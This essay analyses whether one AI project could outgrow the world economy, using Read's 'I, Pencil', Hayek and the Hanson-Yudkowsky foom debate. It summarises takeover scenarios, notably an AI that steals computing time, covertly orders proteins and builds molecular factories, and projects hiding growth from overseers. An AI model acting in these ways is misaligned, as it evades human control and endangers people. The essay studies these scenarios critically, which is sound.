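# Leonard Read's "I, Pencil" and the argument that no single AI project can outgrow the world economy

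## What "I, Pencil" says and what "local foom" means

"I, Pencil" is a short essay in defence of free markets by the American writer Leonard Read. Its best-known claim is that no single person knows how to make a pencil. Read meant this as a lesson about government, but others have since used the same idea as a reason to doubt "local foom", a scenario in which one AI project improves itself so fast that it leaves the rest of the world behind and overpowers it. The economist Robin Hanson makes essentially this argument, and the writer Matt Ridley made it in 2015 using the pencil example.

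Read founded the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) in 1946 and was its president until he died in 1983. The foundation promotes free-market economics, and its magazine, *The Freeman*, first printed the essay in December 1958.

### The pencil and its suppliers

*I, Pencil* (Read, 1958) is narrated by a pencil, a Mongol 482 from the Eberhard Faber company, which traces its family tree back to a cedar in northern California or Oregon. Loggers need saws, trucks and rope to fell the cedar and haul it away, so Read also counts the steelworkers, the hemp growers and everyone who helped produce the loggers' coffee. A mill in San Leandro, California, cuts the logs into pencil-length slats, then dries, tints and waxes them. Read includes the men who poured the concrete for the dam that powers the mill. Trains carry sixty carloads of slats across the country to a factory with $4 million of buildings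 and machinery. There, one machine cuts eight grooves in each slat, and another lays leads in every other slat and glues a second slat on top. Each glued pair yields eight pencils.

The lead is graphite from Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) mixed with clay from Mississippi, baked for hours at 1,850 degrees Fahrenheit, and treated with substances including a Mexican wax. The ferrule, the metal band that holds the eraser, is brass, so it depends on people who mine zinc and copper. Factice, a rubber-like product made from sulfur chloride and rapeseed oil from the Dutch East Indies, does the erasing, and rubber only binds it. No one involved, including the president of the pencil company, contributes more than a tiny part of the know-how, and nearly all of them work for what their pay will buy rather than because they want a pencil.

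Economists call this arrangement the division of labour. Specialists split production among themselves and exchange what they make. The knowledge involved is dispersed, meaning that many people each hold part of it and no one holds all of it.

Read uses the list to argue that no one person knows how to make a pencil, that no "master mind" directs the people who make one, and that governments should therefore leave creative activity free. The first two claims are descriptive, and the third is political.

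An argument about AI can leave out Read's politics, since someone could want the state to license every AI laboratory and still believe that no laboratory can manage without the world's suppliers. But the argument needs his claim about know-how, in a stronger form than he gave it. The fact that no one person can make a pencil today does not show that a single organisation could never collect the knowledge. The claim about the master mind has the same gap. Read observes that nobody directs the work and concludes that nobody could. He supports that step by comparison with a tree, which only God can make, and this is rather good rhetoric but a weak argument.

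### Why Hayek thought no planner could do it

Milton Friedman, the economist who retold the pencil's story in his television series *Free to Choose*, wrote in an afterword to "I, Pencil" that the essay illustrates two older ideas. One is Adam Smith's "invisible hand", the cooperation that arises without coercion when people trade for their own ends. The other is Friedrich Hayek's account of dispersed knowledge.

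In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued against central planning, the direction of a whole economy by one authority under one plan. He did not object to planning itself, since everyone who decides how to use resources is planning. The dispute was over who should plan, and he judged each arrangement by how fully it used what people already know.

Hayek concedes to the planners that a body of well-chosen experts may well command the best scientific knowledge. But he points to another kind, "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living from knowing which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty. Someone in a factory knows that a machine is idle, or that surplus stock could keep the firm going through an interruption in supplies. Hayek argues that such facts are as useful to society as a better technique, and that only the people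 on the spot have them.

Sending it all to the planner would run into two problems. First, the facts keep changing. Production stays steady only because people make new arrangements every day, with one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver. Second, a central authority works from statistics, and compiling them requires lumping together items that differ in location and quality. The decision may depend on exactly those differences.

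Prices get around this problem, as Hayek shows with the example of tin. Whether a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world or a source of supply disappears, tin becomes more expensive, and its users economise without needing to know why. Some switch to substitutes, which makes the substitutes scarcer, so the people who use those economise too, and then so do the users of the substitutes' substitutes. In the end, tens of thousands of people have adjusted in the right direction, though perhaps only a handful know what happened. The others needed to know only how hard tin had become to get compared with other things, which they could tell from the price.

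Hayek allows that it is "just conceptually possible" for one mind with all the information to reach the same solution as the market. Even that mind, he adds, would have to attach a number much like a price to each scarce resource, to avoid reworking the entire problem after every small change. So his objection is about getting the knowledge into one place, and much less about how well anyone could think once it was there. This matters for AI because people usually expect a very capable AI system to think better and faster. Whether it could also gather the knowledge is a question of fact that Hayek's 1945 essay can't settle.

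Read's "know-how" also differs somewhat from the knowledge Hayek had in mind. The owner of a surplus stock could easily describe it to others, though the description would soon be out of date. A machine operator's feel for the machine is harder to convey. It is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down, and often cannot. Hayek touches on it when he remarks how much people have to learn in any job after their theoretical training. A project aiming at autarky, or producing what it needs without trading with others, would need both kinds of knowledge. Hayek thought even a large mechanised plant was far from self-sufficient, since it relies on the market for roof tiles, stationery and a thousand kinds of equipment.

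### The objections to Read

Read's main critics accept that the know-how is dispersed, but they dispute his claim that no master mind directs the work. They suggest governments and managers as candidates for that role.

In *I Pencil*, a blog post that calls the pencil a product of the mixed economy, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2011) revisits the inputs Read lists. He writes that the cedar probably grew in a forest managed by a federal or state agency, under a policy that went back some fifty years, that most of the workers learned their basic skills in public schools, and that the railway network owed its existence to an Act of Congress. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, answered in *Why John Quiggin Is Wrong About I, Pencil* that nearly 90% of the American timber harvest comes from private land, and that the Great Northern Railway ran from St. Paul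 to Seattle without federal land grants and never went bankrupt. The timber figure is national and dates from decades after 1958, so it is weak evidence of where the cedar for a pencil made that year grew. The railway is a fair counterexample to the idea that only governments can get such lines built.

The economist Tim Harford (2020), in *The Next Fifty Things That Made the Modern Economy*, adds a story about graphite. In the late 1700s, French pencil-makers imported high-quality graphite from Borrowdale in the English Lake District. When war broke out, England cut off the supply, knowing that graphite was also useful for casting cannonballs. Graphite had become a bottleneck, an input that is hard to increase and so limits total output however fast the other inputs grow. Nicolas-Jacques Conté, a French army officer, got around the shortage by mixing clay with low-grade powdered graphite,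 and the French government gave him a patent. Harford isn't sure Conté would have taken the trouble without the prospect of a patent. It matters more for AI that a single inventor removed the bottleneck.

This weakens Read's political argument more than his description of the know-how behind a pencil. If one agency looks after the forest and another runs the schools, the pencil still depends on many organisations, none of which could make it alone.

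The objection about managers is more serious. Eberhard Faber became part of Newell Rubbermaid, a conglomerate that had more than 20,000 employees when Quiggin wrote, and somebody evidently saw a benefit in directing all those people instead of buying each service on the market. Harford also points out that employees respond to the boss, not to prices. Kevin Carson (2023), an anarchist who dislikes both the state and the large corporation, goes further in *I, Pencil Revisited*, though much of his essay concerns the land grants and colonial force behind Read's supply chain. He argues that FedEx and UPS have essentially the same managerial hierarchies as the Post Office that Read mocked. Large corporations also move goods between their divisions at internal prices, in a system he likens to that of Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency. And he contends that the main aim of "scientific management",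 the engineer Frederick Taylor's movement, was to make production depend as little as possible on what workers know. If so, managers were working to collect knowledge that would otherwise have stayed dispersed among workers.

Carson also mentions that Eberhard Faber got its cedar from its own lumber mill in Florida until the mill burned down in 1896. This is an example of vertical integration, in which a firm makes for itself what it would otherwise buy from suppliers.

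In Read's defense, the think tank's article says that by "forcibly directing" he meant government force, and that he never denied that bosses exist. *The BBC's critique of 'I, Pencil' misses the point*, Ben Johnson's reply to an earlier version of Harford's piece in the Acton Institute's Religion & Liberty Online, separates proximate from ultimate causes. Workers obey managers, but managers who ignore market prices soon lose their workers. Johnson similarly argues that commerce needs roads but roads alone don't create it, and he points out that Read was no anarchist. A commenter under Quiggin's post cited Ronald Coase, the economist who asked why firms exist. On this reading, some work goes to firms through the market because firms do it more efficiently, so the firm is itself a market outcome. Quiggin answered that "the market" can mean either trade at quoted prices or everything in the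 economy that happens without direct government intervention, and that Coase's question only makes sense on the first meaning.

The reply has some force as a defence of Read's politics, but it concedes most of the critics' case against the claim that nobody directs the work. Both sides now agree that one organisation can consciously direct tens of thousands of people. The limit Johnson describes lies outside the firm, in the markets where it buys and sells. Quiggin notes that the boundary between firm and market moves all the time, as firms contract out some activities and bring others in-house. The question for AI is how far a single organisation could push that boundary.

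Carson, though hostile, agrees that Read is right, as far as he goes, about distributed knowledge and the usefulness of prices. Harford accepts that Read may even be right about a pure free market, "but his pencil doesn't prove it".

### Self-improvement, foom and decisive advantage

The AI terms come largely from an online debate in late 2008 between Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

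In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves AI systems, including itself, and each improvement helps with the next. Yudkowsky's example is an AI system asked to find a better way to store and retrieve memories, which looks like any other programming problem. Because the system itself stores and retrieves memories, it can rewrite its own code to use a better method if it finds one, then work on the next problem with a better memory.

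Yudkowsky compares the effect to a bond that pays $10 a year. An investor who spends each payment has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three, so the total grows linearly. If the investor buys more bonds with each payment instead, the total y grows in proportion to its size, dy/dt = r·y, where r is the interest rate, so it grows exponentially. Yudkowsky doubts that equations like this can describe a real self-improving AI, but he uses them to explain why he does not expect past trends to continue. He thinks the future will contain a feedback loop that the past lacked.

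"Foom" is his word for what might follow, "a fast, local increase in capability". He uses "fast" to mean weeks or hours. The system would end up far ahead of anything else and could quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades. Local foom is very fast self-improvement confined to one AI system or project, while the rest of the world stays near its old pace. Hanson opened the debate with a similar scenario about an imaginary company, UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It keeps the main improvements to itself and continues until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries.

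A project in that position might have a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all its rivals together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the idea, and readers discussed it in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group. One reader offered the examples of Cortés and Pizarro, who each brought down an empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that the Spanish owed much of their success to disease and to the many local rebels who joined them. The objection is sound as history, and it also shows that a decisive advantage does not require self-sufficiency, since the Spanish won with other people's help.

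### Fast and concentrated are different things

Whether AI progress will be fast and whether it will be concentrated in one project are separate questions. Progress could be very fast but shared among thousands of firms that improve together and sell to one another, or slow but concentrated in one company that pulls ahead over decades. Yudkowsky remarked that most people who reject his scenario object to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local". In a passage quoted on the wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, Hanson says he never disputed that an economy based on AI would grow faster than today's. The issue for him is how fast one AI system grows relative to the rest of the world.

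"I, Pencil" is mainly relevant to whether growth would be concentrated in one project. Read's list of suppliers gives a reason to doubt that one member of an economy of interdependent specialists could run far ahead of the others for long while it still needs what they make. The list would look much the same whether that economy doubled in size every twenty years or every month, so it is little help in predicting how fast the whole economy could grow.

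Speed does affect concentration, though. Later in the debate Hanson wrote that he found the growth rate in Yudkowsky's scenario, such as a doubling in an hour, the hardest part to believe, because the key issues came from growth happening much faster than other teams could react. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took a similar view in the comments on Grace's post. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such rapid changes, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

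## The case that AI progress depends on the whole economy

Hanson expects many firms and countries to share in AI progress, because he thinks each part of a modern economy improves mainly with help from the other parts. Put as strongly as possible, the argument goes like this:

1. Making advanced products takes dispersed knowledge, which no single person or organisation holds.
2. Improving those products takes dispersed knowledge too, because most improvements are small and come from many different makers and users.
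3. A project that cuts itself off loses access to most of those improvements, and a project that keeps trading passes many of its own gains on to suppliers, customers and imitators.
4. So the parts of the economy grow together, and no single project outgrows the rest.

Only the first premise comes from Read, and the argument extends it from individuals to organisations. He described how people make pencils but said little about how they make better ones. Local foom is a scenario about improvement, so the argument depends mostly on the second premise, which could be false even if the first is true. For example, Conté needed suppliers to make pencils, but he worked out the new recipe for the lead himself.

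The third premise has two halves because few real projects are isolated from the economy. A laboratory that bought and sold nothing would soon fall behind, but nobody proposes to run one. The argument is harder to make about a laboratory that buys whatever it needs and keeps its best work to itself, as Hanson's imaginary UberTool does. In that case, it holds only if gains spread even when the winner doesn't want them to.

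### "Dreams of Autarky"

The economic reasoning predates the debate with Yudkowsky. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999, revised 2001) addressed his fellow futurists, who expect enormous changes within a century. He noted that most smart and knowledgeable people don't share that expectation, and that futurists like to attribute the disagreement to other people's wishful thinking. But outsiders can explain futurist beliefs the same way, so he looked for a bias on his own side. He proposed that futurists expect "an unrealistic degree of autarky, or independence" in future technologies and societies.

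Hanson offers an evolutionary explanation for this mistake. A cell makes most of what it needs, and so did most small tribes until a few centuries ago. Worldwide specialisation is recent, and Hanson thinks people's minds have not yet adapted to it, which would also explain why they are so willing to restrict trade between nations. He finds the same mistake in six popular visions of the future, including space colonies. European settlers in the Americas could farm much as they had at home, but a colony in space could import only a tiny fraction of its physical inputs from Earth. He points out that self-sufficient colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier, yet hardly anyone wants to build them.

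The psychological explanation is a guess. If it is right, futurists should distrust their intuitions about independent AI projects, but such projects might still be possible. Hanson needs an economic argument to make the case that they are unlikely.

The vision closest to local foom is what Hanson calls a "local singularity", in which a small country or large corporation follows much the same course as UberTool, rapidly and at first quietly. In one version, a computer program learns to improve itself. Hanson objects to an assumption behind every version, that of "a very powerful but autonomous area of technology". Progress in the field would have to depend only on advances in that field, which a small group could keep producing at will, and it would have to be enough to take over the world. He writes that no technology so far has fitted this description. As in the later debate, he does not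 object to fast growth. By his figures, the world economy doubled roughly every 200,000 years before farming, every 1,000 years before industry, and every 15 years over the last century or so, and he says it is "not crazy" to imagine still faster growth.

Hanson uses chips as an example of progress that depends on everyone else. Designing smaller chips keeps getting harder, but a richer world can afford to spend more on the problem. Suppose each generation of chips costs twice as much to develop as the last. A chipmaker can pay for the next generation only if its customers spend more, and they can spend more because farms, banks and hospitals have become more productive, partly by using the previous generation. If the chipmaker kept its chips to itself, it would have to cover the doubled cost alone. Hanson adds that when regions were isolated from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

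This mechanism differs from Read's because the outside world supplies money as well as know-how. A project would therefore stay dependent even if it had learned everything its suppliers know. But a project with patient investors could do without customers for quite a while.

Hanson concedes that high levels of autarky are "not physically impossible", but he suspects people won't think the benefits worth the costs. Small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but so are small groups that trade, and the traders remain far ahead. This is a good reason to expect most firms to keep trading, but a weaker reason to rule out local foom, because a single project willing to bear the costs would be enough, and it could keep trading until it no longer needed to.

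In the essay, Hanson underestimated how much general knowledge one piece of software could hold. He doubted that anyone would soon build software modules with broad common sense, except perhaps by copying human minds. He thought software might collectively become much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single module that could pass for human in conversation. Today's large language models are such modules, and the same model can draft a contract, explain a diagnosis and write a program. This error weakens his account of production less, since the companies that train these models still rely on others for chips and electricity.

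### Small insights, leaks and secrets

Hanson's main historical case for the second premise is Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer he brought up in the opening posts of his debate with Yudkowsky. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help a team improve its own tools. In 1968 his team showed a mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Hanson knows of nobody who came closer to carrying out the UberTool plan, and Engelbart had a head start in what Hanson considers the most powerful invention of the century. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving tools.

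Hanson doubts that it would have helped Engelbart much to travel forward in time and see a demonstration of modern software. He argues that most tools need a few key ideas and also "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of builders and users. Some of these insights are presumably tacit knowledge, which a demonstration can't convey. But one team is weak evidence, and the loss of funding may explain much of what happened to it. Engelbart's team also got better tools without getting better at thinking, which is roughly how Yudkowsky distinguishes their case from AI.

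Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest, and several of them support the third premise. When firms need inputs from one another, the winner's suppliers gain too. When information leaks, rivals copy the best design, and shared standards make the leaked information easier to use. He returned to this in a later post, *Shared AI Wins*, about AI systems that share content. But other factors widen the gap. Earlier wins may help a firm win again, laws may stop competitors from sharing, and a product's quality may depend on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones.

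Our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, whereas farming and industry left a much smaller gap between winners and losers. Hanson attributes the difference mainly to information leaking more easily, and takes it as a good sign for the future. But it is a good sign only if information keeps leaking, and an AI company has strong reasons to prevent that.

A commenter made much the same point when Hanson reposted parts of *Dreams of Autarky* during the debate. The commenter was worried about companies like Google, rather than isolated groups, because they take from the rest of the world without giving back everything they build. Such a company can develop a set of improving tools that nobody outside can use. It loses only the money it could have made by selling them, a cost it can absorb "a drop at a time". This seems the right objection to press, because it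 accepts the first two premises and disputes only how much of a winner's gains reach others. In the same comments, Hanson told Yudkowsky that computing and manufacturing are both old enough to have adapted reasonably well to present circumstances. He acknowledged that circumstances will change, but asked whether anyone really knows in which direction.

### The later version in "The Age of Em"

Hanson restated his case in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy of emulated human brains. Luke Muehlhauser reproduced the relevant passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016) and called Hanson one of the best-informed critics of a local intelligence explosion.

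In the version of local foom Hanson attacks there, a small team finds a big innovation in the overall design of its AI system. Within days to months, the system is better than the rest of the world put together at some combination of innovating and stealing. He thinks this story looks "suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot". Stealing matters because a thief gets other people's improvements without trading for them, which would get around the third premise. But the system would have to steal faster than everyone else, including other AI systems, could protect themselves.

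Hanson gives fifteen reasons for thinking it unlikely, and the ones closest to the pencil argument concern where improvements come from. He writes that most economic progress does not come from basic research, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. He compares brains to cities and economies, very complex systems in which architecture matters less than "a mass of capable detail". If AI systems are similar, one would become capable through many separate additions, as a city becomes rich, and no single discovery would put it far ahead. Hanson also thinks humans beat the other primates mainly by sharing culture, and that human brains differed only modestly from theirs.

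Some of the fifteen points have held up better than others. Hanson wrote that architecture had mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research, and that proposals for new architectures were increasingly rare. A year later, researchers at Google published the transformer, an architecture that mattered a great deal because today's large language models are built on it. But publishing it let every other laboratory use it, and Hanson would have expected the gains to spread that way. A commenter under Muehlhauser's post complained that the works Hanson cites support a much weaker case than his wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed.

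It is unclear whether recent progress in AI has changed Hanson's view of local foom. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, partly because people would know more about the problem later. In September and October 2026, he wrote mostly about cultural drift on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*. One post from those months, *Don't Other AIs*, discusses "othering", the habit of treating outsiders as alien, but none of the posts is about local foom.

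### From pencils to microprocessors

Ridley (2015) uses Read's pencil for a different purpose in *Among The Machines, Not Within The Machines*, his answer to a question from the website Edge about machines that think. He argues that human intelligence is collective, spread over many people who each hold a part. In his account, exchange and specialisation transformed the species more by connecting people than by changing individual brains. Without exchange and specialisation, humans would have remained rare hunter-gatherers, as the Neanderthals did despite their huge brains. Computers likewise disappointed as single machines, and remarkable things began to happen when the internet connected them. Ridley therefore expects machine intelligence to make the most difference through connections among machines rather than within individual ones.

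He does not discuss foom, and his claim wouldn't rule it out, since one company could own the whole network. As a forecast, his claim was about half right. Many of the biggest advances since 2015 have come from individual models, so much of the progress did happen within the machines. But developers trained those models on text that millions of people had put online.

Microprocessors are a better test of the argument than pencils, because chips help to design chips. The software engineer Ramez Naam used Intel as an example in 2010. Hundreds of people work on each new Intel chip, and faster chips let the company run more sophisticated simulations and do more of the design work with software. Yet Intel's growth slowed as it got larger, and so did Google's. Naam's explanation was that positive feedback tends to run into negative feedback, which slows it down.

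Magnus Vinding quotes this example at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence*, and adds that even a company like Intel is a tiny part of the world economy and depends on it entirely. Vinding cites Hanson and never mentions Read, but his reasoning is much like Read's. He argues that people build each new tool with "an enormous conglomerate of tools", and that human ingenuity is just one component. If a million times as many agents suddenly worked on better software, he argues, hardware production and energy would soon become the bottlenecks. Elsewhere he notes that most machines and power technologies already reach 15 to 40 percent of the efficiency that physics allows. Better design could therefore improve them by a factor of 2.5 to 7 at most, and further growth would require building more of them.

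The Intel example has an obvious weakness. Intel's computers helped human designers, who did not themselves think any faster, and an AI system that replaced the designers would remove that limit. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) asks whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away. He estimates from current data that the feedback loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, but says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. His estimate concerns how fast AI can improve, so it depends little on Read's argument and counts against a worldwide explosion as much as a local one.

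### How much the slow parts hold back the fast ones

Some simple arithmetic shows what a bottleneck does. The calculation is an illustration that none of these writers gives, and the 80% in it is an invented figure. Suppose a share p of the work becomes k times faster while the rest stays as it was. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) for the unchanged part and p/k for the faster part, so the whole speeds up by

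1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If AI does 80% of the work of developing a new AI system a hundred times faster, the whole job takes 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208 of the original time, a speedup of about 4.8 times. Doing that 80% a thousand times faster raises the speedup only to 4.98. It cannot exceed 5 while the remaining fifth of the work takes as long as before. But if AI could do 99% of the work a hundred times faster, the speedup would be about 50, so the result depends heavily on how much of the work AI can't speed up.

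Hanson's essay gives real shares of GDP for another case, nanotechnology, which is the control of matter atom by atom. Some futurists expected it to produce small factories that could make almost anything, including copies of themselves. Hanson replied that manufacturing took about 15% of GDP at the time and the equipment for it about 5%, and that nanotechnology alone could make only the equipment cheap. If the equipment became free, the economy could produce 1/0.95, or about 1.05 times as much. If all of manufacturing became free, it could produce about 1.18 times as much, but this would also require automating quality control, waste management and error recovery, which Hanson thought would take far more advanced AI than existed then.

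The formula assumes that every unit of output needs the same amounts of each kind of work, and that doing more of the fast kind never saves any of the slow kind. In practice people do substitute, as the users of tin did in Hayek's example. A laboratory short of computing power might have its extra AI researchers choose experiments more carefully, so that it needs to run fewer of them.

Economists have a standard formula that allows for this, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies it to AI research. With K for computing power and L for thinking work, the pace of research is

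(aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here a is the weight on computing power, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, a shortage of either input limits output. Setting ρ to −1 gives the simpler formula above. Forethought, a research organisation, considers the case where ρ is −0.2. In that case, if computing power stays fixed, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30.

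As L grows, its term shrinks toward zero, so the limit is a^(1/ρ) times K. With equal weights on the two inputs, that is 32 times the starting pace, but it would be only 2 times if ρ were −1. The limit therefore depends heavily on ρ, which is hard to know in advance. A limit of about 30 is not very reassuring, since a laboratory working at that pace would make a year's progress in about twelve days. If it kept the gains to itself, that might well be enough for a decisive advantage.

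Bottlenecks also affect who shares in the gains. A feedback loop that involves only software could run inside one company. If AI has to improve chips as well, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues, the explosion would most likely involve the United States and countries in the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, with power spread among the owners of algorithms, chips and that supply chain. If the loop also included the rest of industry, power would spread more widely still, and China and the Gulf states might be more likely to play a large part. The case against local foom is therefore stronger if AI progress needs more physical production.

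## The case that one project could still pull far ahead

A pencil company doesn't need to know how to make brass, because it can buy the ferrules. If it found a way to halve the cost of a pencil, it could take most of the pencil market while knowing nothing about mining or forestry. A company can therefore depend on other people's knowledge and still beat its rivals. Hanson's critics build on this point. They mostly accept Read's account of how people make things today, but deny that dispersed knowledge would hold back a sufficiently capable AI.

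### Buying inputs and keeping secrets

A pencil monopoly wouldn't give anyone much power, since people spend little on pencils and could use pens instead. But if an AI project built a system that could do most mental work, the project's market would be a large part of the economy, and it could use the income to buy whatever it couldn't make.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) describes an AI that buys from the outside economy only until it can make what it needs itself. It begins by rewriting its own software and by buying or stealing time on other people's computers. Later it emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some of them within 72 hours. It uses the proteins to build molecular factories, which then build much faster processors. The laboratories charge their usual price for a routine service and don't learn what the proteins are for,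 so few of the AI's gains reach its suppliers.

The step from proteins to factories is the weakest. Yudkowsky's example of what would open this route was predicting protein structure, which Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely achieved in 2020, but no molecular factories followed. This counts against his example more than against the general idea, because predicting a protein's shape is much easier than designing a working factory, and he allowed that an AI might find a cleverer route.

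In a 2008 post about nanotechnology, Yudkowsky acknowledged that a software company buying its chips from Intel and its electricity from a utility can't improve either of them, so its gains compound only through the work it does itself. He guessed that nobody could take over the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950, because the computing industry relies on a supply chain of chip factories. A nanofactory that could copy itself would be different, since it would contain its own supply chain. Even then, he could imagine a gradual path in which machines make 25% of their own parts, then 50%, then 90%, while many countries stay close behind one another.

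This is fairly close to Hanson's view of the present. The two views differ on whether technology will ever shrink a supply chain enough for one project to own it.

The commenter who worried about companies like Google imagined a firm that buys freely and keeps its best tools private. The commenter thought it would have to outpace its competitors in many fields, and that it could continue at least until the competition authorities noticed. Hanson answers in a later post that the project would have to keep other ventures from using its key innovation throughout its explosive growth. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes that post and replies that a superintelligent system could build its own highly productive economy from scratch, whatever the human economy looked like. A commenter objected that the system becomes superintelligent only after it has pulled ahead, so its superintelligence can't explain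 why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth.

That objection seems right. Early on, the project would have to keep its secrets the way companies ordinarily do. But companies do keep secrets for months or years, and whether that is long enough depends on how fast the project grows.

### How long a small project would need

Some invented numbers show how much the growth rate matters. Suppose a project starts at one thousandth of the size of a world economy that doubles every 15 years, which is roughly the current rate. If the project doubles every d years, it equals the rest of the economy after t years, where

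t × (1/d − 1/15) = log₂(1000) ≈ 9.97

A project that doubles every year catches up in about 10.7 years, and one that doubles every month does so in about 10 months. Starting size matters much less than growth rate. If the project that doubles every month started at a tenth of the size, it would need only about three more months.

The rest of the economy might speed up too. Hanson expects the whole economy to double every few months or faster after a transition brought about by AI. If the rest doubled every three months, the project that doubles monthly would need about 15 months to catch up, and the one that doubles yearly would keep falling further behind.

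The dispute is about whether suppliers could provide enough for the project to keep growing at the same rate. Suppose it spends half its income on inputs. At the start, it buys an amount equal to one two-thousandth of what everyone else produces, too little to notice. By the time it is as large as the rest of the economy, it buys half of what the rest produces, up from a quarter one doubling earlier. If it doubles monthly, its suppliers have one month to redirect another quarter of that output to it. They could not build the mines and chip factories that quickly. Prices would rise and the project would slow down, unless it could make the inputs itself faster than they could. If the suppliers did keep up, they would be growing too, which is what Hanson predicts.

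This limit would hardly constrain a project that spent 1% of its income on inputs. A project might spend that little for a while if it were improving software on computers it already owned. It also might not need to match the rest of the economy to gain a decisive advantage, so the limit could take effect too late to prevent this.

### Copies of one mind

Knowledge is dispersed partly because of human limits. A person takes decades to train, can read only a small fraction of what others have written, and can pass on a skill only by teaching it. An AI need not have these limits. As Anna Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, put it, designing the first AI takes research, but making another only takes copying software. Each copy could also share what it learned at work with the others.

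Yudkowsky uses a 1999 chess game to show how much people lose by being unable to copy skills. Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team" of more than fifty thousand people, about five thousand of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best individual members, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. If the players had been AIs, they could have copied the best player's skill to everyone, or assigned a different line to each of a hundred copies of one player and combined the results. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, and he accepts that this substantially weakens the evidence.

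Yudkowsky makes a similar point about civilisation. He suspects that the computing power people actually apply to a problem such as improving AI is small enough for a moderately well-funded project to buy, even though the neurons of seven billion people together perform something like 10²⁶ operations per second. Most people are not scientists, and scientists spend years at school and much of their working time on other things. They also repeat one another's thinking because speech carries so little information.

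He supports this by observing that science hasn't sped up much as the number of scientists has grown. He admits that this could be because problems are getting harder, or because each discovery has to wait for an earlier one, and either would slow down a population of AIs too. He prefers to blame human institutions, but adds that the sociology of science isn't really his field. His uncertainty weakens the argument from copying, which works only if the waste comes from people rather than from the problems.

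Copying also helps less with some kinds of knowledge. Reading everything ever written would not reveal which steamer will sail half empty next week, or how a particular machine feels when it is about to jam. Copies placed in every port and factory could learn such things, but the people there would have to let them in, and many of those people make a living from knowing what others don't. Copies also need computers, and Salamon expects AIs to multiply only until another one would earn less than its computing costs, unless they get the hardware by other means, such as hacking.

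### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

An AI that could be copied would still need to keep improving to leave everyone else behind. Whether it could do so depends on what Yudkowsky calls "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which is how much further improvement an AI gets each time it uses its thinking to give itself better algorithms, or more or faster hardware.

He explains the idea with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. The important number is k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is 0.5, one neutron leads to half a neutron, then a quarter, and so on, and the total never exceeds two. If k is above 1, the total keeps growing until something stops it. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. That was slow enough to control only because about 0.6% of the neutrons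 came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone had produced the same k, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

For AI he distinguishes three possibilities:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each further gain takes exponentially more work, so self-improvement soon peters out.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI speeds up growth, but any one system contributes only a tiny part of the total. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson hasn't confirmed it.
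- **Explosion (k well above 1, with short delays).** A system can reinvest its gains at once, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

The delays matter as much as k does. An investment that pays 0.1% an hour, reinvested every hour, grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than one that pays a hundredfold after twelve months. Yudkowsky therefore expects an AI to rewrite its code and rent existing computers long before it builds factories. If he is right, the suppliers in Read's list would have little influence on the early stages of the AI's growth.

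His main evidence that returns are large comes from human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though one might expect that if each improvement in intelligence were much harder than the last. The brain's energy use also suggests large returns. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same thinking on 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, evolution would have kept the energy saving and brains would have shrunk. Instead they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so extra thinking must have continued to be worth the extra energy.

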